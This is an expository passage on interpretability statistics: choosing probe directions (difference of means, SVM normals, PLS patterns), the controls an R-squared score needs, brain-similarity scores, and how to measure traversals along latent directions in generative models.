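Brain researchers still use the method. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it through the software package MNE-Python. The method does not solve the grey-hair problem. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that when two brain processes are correlated, a pattern for one will usually also highlight channels that record the other.

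### Yes-or-no features and the difference of means

For a yes-or-no feature such as glasses, the covariance direction has a simple form. Let n₁ of the n examples have the feature and n₀ lack it, with mean latent vectors μ₁ and μ₀, and code the labels as 1 and 0. The mean label is n₁/n, so on centred data

Xᵀy = n₁(1 − n₁/n)μ₁ − n₀(n₁/n)μ₀ = (n₁n₀/n)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Scaling this to length one gives w₁, the first PLS weight vector. On unscaled data, w₁ therefore points along the difference between the class means, even if the classes are of unequal size. Larsen and colleagues computed their attribute vectors in the same direction by subtracting average faces. The moustaches that appeared when they made faces male are the same kind of side effect as the grey hair.

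A popular alternative is the normal of a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is the vector perpendicular to the flat boundary that separates the two classes with the widest possible margin. Giardina, Paria and Adhikari (2022), in *A naive method to discover directions in the StyleGAN2 latent space*, describe how InterFaceGAN uses it. The system's developers generated 500,000 faces, scored each for an attribute with a trained network, and fitted an SVM to the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They then used the SVM's normal as the editing direction.

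An SVM normal is a filter, since its purpose is to separate the classes. It can tilt away from the difference of means to avoid directions in which examples within each class vary a lot. Least squares on yes-or-no labels does the same. In the example with weights (1, 2), its direction is 63 degrees from the difference of means.

The two kinds of direction are sometimes almost the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the difference of means with the weights of a logistic regression, another linear classifier, in two language models. For compassion, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model. The 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees and occurred where the two classes overlapped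 most.

The vectors also differ in length. Adding the full difference of means moves the average example without the feature to the average example with it, so its length is a natural unit for traversal steps. A classifier's weight vector provides no such unit. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows a case where a classifier's vector points in roughly the right direction but is much too short.

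### Testing patterns on image classifiers

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to measure how much an image classifier's output depends on a concept such as stripes. The vector is usually the normal of a linear classifier trained on the network's latent vectors for images with and without the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) replaced this normal with a pattern, a vector found by regressing each latent coordinate on the concept label. For yes-or-no labels, the pattern is again the difference of means.

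The first comparison between the classifier's normal and the pattern used simulated points with a known concept direction. Multiplying the latent number that carried the concept by 1,000 made the concept's true shift 1,000 times larger, but made the corresponding weight in a logistic regression 1,000 times smaller. When noise was added along a slanted line, the classifier's normal turned away from the concept direction, which reduced the noise's effect on its output, while the pattern stayed on the concept direction.

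For their tests on real networks, they needed a concept they could add or remove without changing the rest of the image. They printed timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and swapped the beaks or wings of computer-generated birds. They took the difference between the latent vectors of an image with and without the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to this direction than the SVM normal was. However, the SVM normal was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

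Pahde and colleagues then used the vectors to correct classifiers that had learned a shortcut. In the skin dataset, they had put timestamps on 1 per cent of the melanoma images and on no others, so a network could learn to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. In the X-ray dataset, they had brightened 20 per cent of the images in one age group. They retrained each network with a penalty on any response to a shift along the concept vector, and tested it on images that all had the timestamp or the extra brightness. The table gives the share that each network classified correctly.

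| Network and dataset | No correction | Best of four classifier-based vectors | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, skin lesions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, hand X-rays | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, skin lesions | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18, hand X-rays | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, hand X-rays | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

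The pattern did better in five of the six cases, but it sometimes lowered accuracy on some images. On skin images without timestamps, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76 with the pattern, but no lower than 0.82 with the classifier-based vectors. For sticking plasters already present in some of the skin photographs, the choice of vector made little difference to accuracy.

These experiments suit patterns well because the researchers inserted the concepts themselves, which limited how strongly the concepts correlated with everything else in the images. In the bird dataset, they chose the other body parts at random. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work, and they recommend classifier weights for detecting a concept.

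### Between the filter and the pattern

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, treat the choice as a matter of degree. They use a version of continuum regression, the family of methods that connects least squares, PLS and principal component regression, and look for the unit vector v that maximises

corr(Xv, y)² · var(Xv)^γ

Setting γ = 0 gives the least-squares direction. Setting γ = 1 gives the PLS direction, which is the difference of means for a yes-or-no feature. As γ grows, v turns towards the first principal component.

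They tested the family on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. In the training data, every water bird had a water background and every land bird a land background. They trained classifiers on the latent vectors of a fixed image network, penalising any response to shifts along v, the vector for the background. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. With γ = 0, accuracy was about 61 per cent for a linear classifier and 63 per cent for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly with γ, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell again as v approached the first principal component. In their main experiments with the difference of means, accuracy with such penalties was above 95 per cent for the linear classifier and above 94 per cent for the nonlinear one. These results are good evidence against the pure filter, but they don't show that γ = 1 is the best choice, since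 the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5.

Fel and colleagues also show that the covariance direction is the right one for removing a feature. If a researcher deletes the part of each latent vector that lies along it, no linear probe can predict the feature from what is left. This result holds even when the feature is correlated with others, but removing grey hair together with age is still a side effect. Deleting the part along β instead can leave the feature predictable. In the example with independent lighting, deleting the part along (1, −1) leaves the sum z₁ + z₂, which still predicts age with an R-squared of 0.2.

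The difference of means can also fail as a direction for changing images. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) tested ways to make an image generator produce a kuvasz, a breed of white dog. One method shifted the generator's internal vectors along the mean for kuvasz pictures minus the overall mean. A classifier recognised the breed in only 6.2 per cent of the resulting images, and many of the images showed a dog standing in profile. A learned direction reached 30.5 per cent. In a simplified model, that direction takes the covariance of the latent vectors into account. The comparison covers only one breed, but the repeated pose suggests that the difference of means included more than the breed.

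Matched pairs of images can help separate a feature from others that correlate with it. Parihar, Dhiman and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is There in Latent Space*, made pairs of faces that differed in a single attribute, for instance by pasting glasses from one photograph onto another. They encoded both faces, subtracted one latent vector from the other, and found the direction that best matched the differences across about ten pairs. Because age, pose and hair were the same within each pair, their correlations with glasses in the wider population could not affect the result. Giardina and colleagues used one pair for each feature, made with a photo editor, but any error in encoding those two images then becomes part of the direction. Parihar and colleagues found that encoding often changed small details of a face, and they combined several pairs to reduce the influence of these changes.

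## What an R-squared score shows, and the controls it needs

Before decoding along a fitted direction, a researcher needs evidence that the probe predicts the feature. For a linear probe, this evidence is usually an R-squared score.

### The formula and the held-out examples

R-squared compares the probe's errors with those of someone who guesses the same value every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

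The sums run over the test examples, and ȳ is the feature's mean over those examples. A probe that does worse than guessing the mean has a negative score. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the feature's standard deviation. If the ages in a set of portraits have a standard deviation of 15 years, even an R-squared of 0.8 leaves a typical error of 6.7 years.

Some studies instead report the correlation r between predictions and true values, or its square. Errors of scale and offset don't affect correlation. If a probe places everyone twice as far from the mean age as they are, in the same direction, r is 1 but R-squared is 0. The squared correlation equals R-squared for a least-squares fit on its own training data, but the two can differ widely on new examples.

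The probe has to be tested on examples it was not trained on, because a probe with many weights can fit even random labels. Holding out examples at random is not enough when they come in related groups. Suppose a dataset has 20 photographs of each of 200 people, and the network's 512 latent numbers identify the person but share no pattern across older faces. A random split puts photographs of the same person in both the training and test sets. The probe can then learn one age per person and predict the held-out photographs almost perfectly, although it would fail on new people. To prevent this, the researcher has to keep all photographs of a person in the same set.

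Recordings made over time have the same problem, because neighbouring moments resemble each other. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) examined regressions that predict brain activity from the latent vectors of language models. Earlier studies had shuffled the recordings before splitting them into training and test sets. With such splits, a trivial feature that captured only the resemblance between neighbouring moments predicted brain activity better than the language models did, and it accounted for most of the variance the models explained. The remedy is to hold out unbroken stretches of the recording for testing.

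### Noisy labels and narrow samples

Errors in the labels put a ceiling on R-squared. If each label is the true value f plus an independent error e, even a probe that recovers f exactly can expect no more than

R²max = var(f) / (var(f) + var(e))

This ratio is the reliability of the labels, which can be estimated from repeated measurements. If two people estimate the ages in the same portraits with independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their estimates equals the reliability of each person's estimates. If that correlation is 0.8, a probe for one person's estimates cannot be expected to exceed an R-squared of 0.8. Averaging the two sets of estimates raises this limit to 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8), or 0.89.

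*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of estimate in a benchmark that compares neural networks with primate brains and behaviour. The researchers split repeated responses to the same image into two halves and correlated the halves to estimate reliability. For behaviour, they divided the correlation between network and human responses by the square root of the reliability. The equivalent correction for R-squared is to divide by the reliability, so a score of 0.72 with a ceiling of 0.8 means that the probe accounts for 90 per cent of the predictable variance. The correction assumes that the errors are independent. If both raters overestimate smokers' ages, their shared error counts as signal and the ceiling is too high.

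R-squared also depends on how much the feature varies in the sample. A probe with a typical error of 5 years scores 0.92 on adults whose ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, since 1 − 25/324 = 0.92. On a group with a standard deviation of 6 years, the same error gives 0.31. Selecting only the youngest and oldest people would raise the score. A difference in R-squared between two datasets, or between two features, therefore may not reflect a difference in the representation. Reporting the error in the feature's own units alongside R-squared makes it easier to tell whether it does.

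### A low score when the information is perfect

A latent vector can determine a feature exactly and still give a linear probe a poor score. Take an angle θ, such as the direction an object faces, that is uniform between −π and π, and suppose the network stores it as two latent numbers, cos θ and sin θ. Anyone could recover the angle from these without error. For the best linear prediction, the necessary quantities are

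cov(θ, cos θ) = 0

cov(θ, sin θ) = (1/2π) ∫ θ sin θ dθ = 1, with the integral from −π to π

var(sin θ) = 1/2

var(θ) = π²/3

The cosine gets no weight, because it has no covariance with the angle or with the sine. The weight on the sine is 1 / (1/2) = 2, so the probe's prediction is 2 sin θ, and its score is

R² = 1² / (1/2 × π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

This probe predicts 115 degrees when the true angle is 90, and almost 0 when the true angle is just under 180. No linear probe can do better, because the label jumps from 180 to −180 degrees where the latent vector barely changes.

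The score also depends on the range of the sample. If the object only turns from −90 to 90 degrees, the same calculation gives an R-squared of 0.99, because the sine is nearly straight over that range. With the full circle, a researcher who suspects that the angle is encoded this way can use cos θ and sin θ as two targets, and each then has an R-squared of 1. Other curved codes can bring the score down to zero. For example, if the feature is the square of a latent number distributed symmetrically around zero, the covariance between the two is zero and a linear probe misses the relationship.

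The researcher may not know which function of the feature to use as a target. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced a method, the Manifold Probe, that learns the function along with the weights. For latent vectors z and feature values y, it looks for a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σ(f(yᵢ) − w·zᵢ − b)² + penalty on the size of w + penalty on sharp bends in f

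The function f must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise the method could reach zero error by making f zero everywhere. After finding the best function, the method finds the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. For the angle stored as a cosine and a sine, it would find two functions, equivalent to sin θ and cos θ, each with an R-squared of 1. No further function would be linearly predictable.

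In its second stage, the method regresses the latent numbers on each learned function. The slopes form a covariance direction for that function, like w₁ for an ordinary feature in PLS. For each value of the feature, multiplying each direction by its function's value and adding them up gives a point in latent space. The points form a curve (for the angle, a circle), which a traversal can follow instead of a straight line.

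Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, with half of them held out. The most predictable function was very close to the release year, so an ordinary linear probe for release year had already come close to finding it. Other functions were also predictable. After a rotation that made them easier to interpret, five of them at layer 16 roughly separated the decades, with held-out R-squared values between 0.34 and 0.44. For 17,381 places in the United States, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual states.

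Modell tested whether the model used the curve for time by adding points on it to the model's vectors and recording which release year the model gave. This raised the probability of years near the target, most strongly at layers 8 and 14, and had little effect from layer 20 on. Success depended heavily on the target year.

The method's derivation assumes that the feature is independent of everything else in the vector, so the method does not solve the problem of correlated features, such as grey hair and age. It also needs many examples relative to the length of the vector, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model. A high R-squared for a learned function means only that the function can be read from the vector. If the function just separates works released before 1990 from later ones, a probe can predict its output perfectly without being able to recover the exact year.

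### High scores for meaningless targets

A high score does not prove that the representation encodes the feature. Researchers who study word meaning commonly use PLS to predict lists of human-chosen properties, called feature norms, from a language model's vectors for words. If the predictions are good, they conclude that the model has learned the properties. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Prediction is not Explanation*.

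The experiments used three sets of norms and the 768-number vectors that the language model BERT assigns to words at layer 0, before it takes context into account. The McRae norms list 2,526 different properties that people named for 541 concrete nouns, such as "bird" for "raven". The Buchanan norms list such properties for 4,436 words. The Binder norms contain ratings of how strongly 534 words relate to each of 62 qualities, such as brightness or taste.

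Herasimchyk and colleagues used 25 and 80 PLS components for the first two sets and 20 for the Binder ratings, with ten-fold cross-validation. They scored the predictions with F1 for the first two sets and rank correlation for the Binder ratings, rather than with R-squared. To compute F1, they took the ten properties with the highest predicted values for each word. F1 combines the share of those ten that are correct with the share of the word's listed properties that they cover. A small neural network did about as well as PLS.

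They then replaced the norms with targets that BERT's vectors should not encode. In one version, each word kept the same number of properties, but the properties were chosen at random. In another, the value for each word and property was the difference in letter count between their names. They also predicted each target from itself, to see how well PLS could do with all the relevant information.

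| Target | Real norms from BERT | Real norms from themselves | Shuffled norms from BERT | Shuffled norms from themselves | Letter counts from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (F1) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder (rank correlation) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The McRae score of 0.25 is almost as high as the method allows. PLS has to compress 2,526 properties into 25 components, and 67 per cent of the properties each belong to only one word. When that word is in the test set, the training data contain no example of the property. A low score on such norms is therefore weak evidence about BERT, and a difference in scores between two sets of norms may only reflect a difference in the highest score the method can reach on each.

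The letter-count result is more striking, because the probe predicted a meaningless target almost as well as real ratings of meaning. The study's text gives the score as 0.73, but its table gives 0.71 and lists 0.73 for predicting the letter counts from themselves. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that the score is high because the letter-count ranking has many ties. Another possible reason is that properties with long names have high values for nearly every word. If the correlation is computed across the 62 properties of each word, a probe could score well by predicting the same average profile for every word.

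In a further test, they gave each McRae noun random categories, so that a raven might be a fruit and a building, and left its other properties unchanged. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They had expected a large drop, because earlier work had shown that word vectors reflect categories. But a raven has only three category properties, and the average noun has 13.4 properties, so a score that pools all of them may not fall far when only the categories are wrong. Scoring the categories separately would have been a more sensitive test.

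Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that such predictions capture geometric similarity, meaning which words lie close to which others, and do not show that individual properties are present in the vectors. To support this, they measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the norms were also among the ten nearest to its predicted properties. The share was 56 per cent for the Binder ratings, 30 per cent for letter counts and 19 per cent for shuffled ratings. This measure separated the real target from the meaningless ones much better than rank correlation did.

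The case against inferring individual properties from the vectors is strong, but the gap between 0.25 and 0.10 is still evidence that BERT's vectors contain information related to the norms. The experiments cover only layer 0 of one model. The researchers argue that the problems come from the norms and the method, and so apply to other vectors, but they did not test this.

Not all of this applies to R-squared. A probe that predicts the same profile for every word can score well on F1 or rank correlation, but its R-squared is at most zero when computed separately for each property. R-squared still needs a ceiling and a meaningless comparison target. Pooling is also still a problem, because an average R-squared over many features can stay high when the probe fails on the one that matters.

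### What each control rules out

A high held-out R-squared can have several explanations besides the network having learned the feature. Each control removes one of them.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation that a drop in the score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure | The procedure produces high scores for any labels |
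| Untrained network | Fits the probe to a network with random weights | The architecture makes the feature readable without training |
| Raw-input baseline | Fits the probe to pixels, word counts or another simple description | The feature was just as easy to read from the input |
| Correlated features held fixed | Compares examples that are alike in the other feature, or includes it in the regression | The probe relies on the other feature |

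When the data come in groups, the researcher should shuffle labels between groups. In the dataset with 20 photographs per person, shuffling the ages photograph by photograph would bring the score down to about zero and make a faulty random split look sound. If the researcher instead gives all 20 photographs of each person another person's age, the probe can still learn one age per person, so the score stays high and exposes the fault. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar idea in language research, the control task of Hewitt and Liang (2019), which gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs.

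Untrained networks often score surprisingly well, as Lotter and colleagues' face network did, because random layers can preserve much of the input. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* found that untrained language models predicted brain activity better than expected, but only because their vectors reflect a sentence's length and its position in the text. A trained network's score is therefore evidence of learning only if it is clearly higher than the untrained network's. Even if it isn't, the trained network may still encode the feature.

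The raw-input baseline can change how a result is interpreted. In 2023, some of the *Beyond Decodability* researchers used probes to find grammatical structure in speech models. They also fitted the probe to a list of the words in each sentence, and concluded that the models' score might come from information about words rather than grammar. Similarly, when trained language models are used to predict brain activity, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors largely account for their scores, and word senses and sentence structure contribute a little more.

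Correlated features are the hardest problem, because neither shuffling nor new test data reveals them. If age and grey hair have a correlation of 0.8, a network that stores only grey hair gives an age probe an R-squared of 0.64. One control is to test the probe only on people with the same hair colour. Another is to predict age from hair colour alone, then from hair colour and the latent vector together, and compute

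(R²both − R²hair) / (1 − R²hair)

If the joint regression reaches 0.90, the latent vector explains 0.26 / 0.36, or 72 per cent, of the variation in age that hair colour leaves over. If the researcher's measure of hair colour is noisy, however, this figure may be higher because the latent vector describes hair colour more accurately than the measure does. The control also covers only the correlated features that the researcher measured.

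### Testing PLS components one at a time

A score for the whole PLS fit does not show whether each component contributes. This matters to anyone who wants to move along the second or third component, or to count how many dimensions a feature occupies. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) introduced tests for single components in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*.

For the first component, the researcher splits the examples into random halves J times. Each time, she fits one-component PLS on one half and computes the correlation r between predictions and labels on the other. She converts each r to arctanh(r), which is closer to normally distributed, and divides the average of these values by a corrected standard error:

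t = mean / (S · √(1/J + n₂/n₁))

Here S is the standard deviation of the J values, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test halves. The term n₂/n₁ accounts for the dependence between splits, which reuse the same examples. With 50 splits into equal halves, it makes the standard error about seven times as large as the usual formula gives.

The approximation behind this test is safe if there are at least 25 examples and the first principal component of the standardised latent numbers accounts for no more than a third of their total variance. Otherwise, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend a permutation test, which keeps the splits fixed, shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels give an average at least as high as the real labels do. The permutation test is exact if the examples are independent, so it can also go wrong when there are several photographs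 of the same person.

To test the second component, the researcher subtracts what the first accounts for and repeats the procedure on the remainder. She continues until a component fails the test. For these later steps, only a variant with a single split has a mathematical guarantee against false positives, though the version with many splits performed well in simulations with up to three subtractions.

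A component can pass the test without being important. In an experiment on ratings of how pleasant English words are, adding components raised the cross-validated R-squared only from 0.601 to 0.625, and standard selection rules kept only two components. The tests still gave p-values of about 10⁻²⁴ for the third component and 10⁻¹¹ for the fourth, because with thousands of words even a tiny improvement is highly significant.

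A significant component also does not have to correspond to a separate property. In the example with two correlated latent numbers, PLS needed a second component to predict a feature equal to z₁, because the first component pointed in a slightly wrong direction. The second component corrected that error, and moving along it alone would not reveal a second property. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also warn that a probe can pass their tests while relying on something other than the intended concept.

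### Predicting the representation from the features

None of these scores measures how much of the representation a feature accounts for. Suppose one of 512 independent latent numbers with equal variance is a person's age. A probe predicts age with an R-squared of 1, but age accounts for only 1/512 (about 0.2 per cent) of the variance of the latent vectors.

Shen and colleagues measure this share by reversing the regression. Their encoding probe predicts the latent vector from a set of named features and is scored by the unexplained variance, 1 − R². They remove one group of features, refit the regression and record how much the unexplained variance rises. The increase is what that group contributes beyond the others, so the method accounts for correlations among the measured features. With only one feature, the reverse regression gives one slope for each latent number, and the vector of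 these slopes points in the covariance direction.

They applied the method to wav2vec2, a speech model that computes 768 numbers for each short slice of a recording. An ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer. But removing speaker identity from the encoding probe raised the unexplained variance less than removing the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements did, so the higher accuracy for speakers does not show that the model mostly represents speakers.

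The result was different in a version of the model trained further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, the features together explained most of the variance, but almost none when speaker identity was left out. Ordinary probes could still predict speech sounds from these layers with better than chance accuracy, although the sounds accounted for a negligible part of the vectors.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues separated grammar from vocabulary, which ordinary probes easily confuse. Removing word vectors from the regression increased the unexplained variance more than removing grammatical features did, both in BERT and in two versions of wav2vec2. But removing grammatical features still increased it, so the connection between words and grammar cannot fully explain why probes find grammar in these models. This conclusion depends on how well the word vectors describe vocabulary,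 because grammatical features may supply some of the vocabulary information that the vectors leave out.

A group with many detailed features has more chances to explain variance than a group with few, and Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking groups by the size of their contributions. Variance is also an imperfect measure of importance. Multiplying one latent number by 10 and dividing the next layer's weight on it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but makes that number's share of the variance much larger.

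### Prediction scores as a measure of similarity to the brain

Neuroscientists use the same regressions to compare networks with the brain. They predict a brain cell's firing rate, instead of a property such as age, from a network's latent vectors, and treat the score as a measure of how closely the network resembles the brain.

The original version of Brain-Score used PLS with 25 components because ordinary regression was slow and not robust enough with so many predictors. Schrimpf and colleagues first reduced each network layer to 1,000 principal components. They then predicted how cells in two visual areas of macaque monkeys, 88 in V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex, responded to 2,560 images. The score for each area was the median correlation between predicted and measured responses on held-out images, averaged over splits. They combined these two scores with a third for similarity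 to human behaviour and ranked dozens of networks. Their premise was that the networks functionally most similar to the brain would contain the most similar mechanisms.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether such scores can identify the right mechanism. On the monkey data, networks with very different architectures received almost equal scores, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in all but one visual area. This could mean that the networks were equally good models of the brain or that the score could not distinguish them.

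One study tested whether these scores identify the right architecture by replacing the brain with an artificial network of known design. It recorded 3,000 units per layer and predicted their responses from six candidate networks, one of which had the same architecture as the target. It used ridge regression instead of PLS, but the two usually predict about equally well, so the results probably apply to both. For most layers, the correct architecture had the highest median score. For several layers in three of the targets, a different architecture did. In one case, the target was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, but the highest score went to CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist who made that mistake about a brain would conclude that it has feedback loops it lacks.

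These were favourable conditions, with no measurement noise and the true architecture among the candidates. Han and colleagues' optimistic reading is that the scores identify networks reasonably well in such conditions, and better with natural images. On their pessimistic reading, the scores depend too much on the choice of images and target, and barely separate broad designs such as convolutional networks and transformers. The pessimistic reading is supported by the network AlexNet, which predicted the monkey's brain about as well as it predicted a copy of itself trained from a different random start. That leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

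More recently, *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argued that a model should count as brain-like only if its internal activity is at least as close to a brain's as one brain's is to another's, and its behaviour matches too.

Some networks already meet the first condition when judged by linear prediction. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. In almost every visual region, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did. This may be partly because the brain scans used as predictors contain measurement noise, whereas a network's latent vectors don't. Several very different models were practically tied for first place.

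Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Each brain region resembles some regions more than others, in a pattern that is stable from person to person, and a model layer that corresponds to a region should have the same pattern. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models with equal scores on a single region differed sharply. The researchers conclude that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a tool to predict brain activity, but that claims about shared computation need stronger evidence.

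The untrained-network control can also miss a real effect of training if it compares only prediction accuracy. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used repeated scans of eight people to find the patterns of brain response that recur when a person sees the same image again. They then measured how much of these patterns each network's predictions covered. In 29 cases, the trained and untrained versions of an architecture had prediction accuracies, measured as correlations, within 0.01 of each other. In 21 of these, the trained version covered more of the patterns, by a margin larger than 90 per cent of the margins between equally accurate human brains. The study covers only early and intermediate visual areas, and its measure still relies on linear regression.

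Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, reversed the regression, as the encoding probe does, by predicting the units of artificial networks from the activity of monkey brain cells. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of objects such as bears, faces and cars. Two monkeys' brains predicted each other equally well. Between networks and brains, prediction worked less well from brain to network, because the networks contained many units that the brain cells could not predict.

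## Moving along the direction, decoding and measuring the result

After choosing a direction, either the probe's coefficients or its weights, the researcher has to test how the decoder's output changes along it. The starting points, steps and measurements she chooses can make the same direction look better or worse.

### Starting points, steps and range

A traversal can start from the average latent vector, the latent vector of a real example or a random sample. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) starts from the average, using a VAE with ten latent dimensions trained on about 44,600 recorded motorway manoeuvres, such as a car cutting into the lane ahead. Starting from the average makes a traversal easy to reproduce, but it shows the decoder's response from only one starting point.

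The response can differ a great deal between starting points. Mammen and colleagues shifted one latent number and fitted curves to the change in physical quantities, such as a car's speed or final sideways position. When they pooled all types of manoeuvre, even a fourth-degree polynomial had an R-squared of only 0.34 to 0.77. Within a single type, a polynomial of degree one to three was enough. Final sideways position changed linearly when a car left the lane to the left, but followed a cubic curve when it crossed several lanes. A researcher should therefore test many starting points and look at the spread of the responses as well as the average.

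If a researcher starts from real examples, she should compare each shifted output with the decoded version of the unshifted vector instead of the original example. Otherwise, she will mistake the autoencoder's reconstruction errors for effects of the traversal.

Step sizes are easiest to compare in standard deviations of the data's own scores along the direction. If u is the direction scaled to length one and Σ is the covariance matrix of the latent vectors, the scores have standard deviation

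σ_u = √(uᵀΣu)

and the traversal consists of the points

z(α) = z₀ + α σ_u u

for values of α such as −3, −2 and so on up to 3. In the earlier example of two latent numbers with a correlation of 0.8, σ_u is 1.34 along one diagonal and 0.45 along the other. A raw step of fixed length is therefore three times as extreme along the second diagonal.

Limits of three standard deviations are common. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) instead used the lowest and highest values in the dataset. In photographs of lemons, they varied one latent number from −3.75 to 3.64 and found that it controlled how close the lemon appeared. They also suggest looking at the real examples with the most extreme values, which gives a check on the decoded ones. Either limit should apply to the final position, not to the size of the shift. If the limit is three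 standard deviations, an example that starts two above the average can move up by only one more.

A latent vector can be atypical even when its score is within the usual range. In the two-number example, moving three steps from the average along the coefficients β gives a vector at a Mahalanobis distance of 5 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 along the first weight vector w₁.

### Measuring the output

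The measuring instrument should be independent of the probe. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a VAE on text strings that describe molecules and fitted linear probes for chemical properties. They then decoded the shifted vectors into molecules and used the chemistry program RDKit to compute each property from the molecule's structure. RDKit had also supplied the probes' labels, but using it for both does little harm when a property follows from the structure by a fixed rule. Using one tool for both is riskier with faces. If a classifier rates people as older when they wear glasses, and the researcher uses it both to label the training faces and to score the traversal, a direction that adds glasses will look like a direction for age.

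Let f_i(α) be the measured feature after starting point i has moved α standard deviations, and let σ_f be the feature's standard deviation in the dataset. The slope over the steps α_k is

slope_i = Σ(α_k − ᾱ)(f_i(α_k) − f̄_i) / (σ_f Σ(α_k − ᾱ)²)

where ᾱ and f̄_i are averages over the steps. A slope of 0.5 means that moving one standard deviation along the direction raises the feature by half a standard deviation.

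To check whether the feature keeps rising, the researcher can rank the K outputs by the measured feature and compare these ranks with the order of the steps. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ_i = 1 − 6Σd_k² / (K(K² − 1))

where d_k is the difference between the two ranks at step k. It equals 1 if the feature rises at every step, however slightly. A face that ages by one week per step has a perfect rank correlation and a slope close to zero, so the two figures belong together.

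Neither figure shows whether the change is even. The Attribute Linearity Score, which Karmali, Parihar and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Semantic Regularization of Latent Spaces in StyleGANs*, introduced, averages the squared gap between the measured feature and a straight line joining its values at the two ends of a path:

[f(t) − f(0) − t(f(1) − f(0))]²

Here t runs from 0 to 1 along the path. On a standard face generator, the score was 1.18 for age and 1.96 for hair, so age changed more evenly. But a direction that has no effect gets a perfect score of 0, and the score does not suit yes-or-no features such as glasses, which should change suddenly.

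To find side effects, the researcher measures every feature she can in the same outputs. She arranges the slopes in a matrix S, where S_jk is the typical slope of feature k when she moves along the direction for feature j. The diagonal entries are the intended changes, and the rest are side effects. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives the side effects per unit of intended change. The spread across starting points also matters here, because a direction that lengthens some people's hair and shortens others' can have an average effect of zero on hair length.

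The last set of figures comes from shifts of the same length in random directions. This control is easy to beat in a large latent space. A random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any given direction, so if the decoder responds linearly, a shift along it produces only about 4 per cent of the largest possible effect. A stricter control is the first PLS weight vector fitted to shuffled labels. It tends to lie along directions in which the latent vectors vary a lot, and shifts along these directions are likely to change the decoder's output strongly in some way.

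Elabid and colleagues started from 50 random molecules and plotted the median and interquartile range of each property. Four properties rose steadily, including the polar surface area and the share of carbon atoms with only single bonds. The probes for these four had held-out R-squared values between 0.80 and 0.90. The probe for the number of rings had a higher R-squared, 0.94, but the number of rings responded less regularly, perhaps because a molecule can only gain or lose whole rings. Difficulty of synthesis, whose probe had an R-squared of 0.64, had an unstable response.

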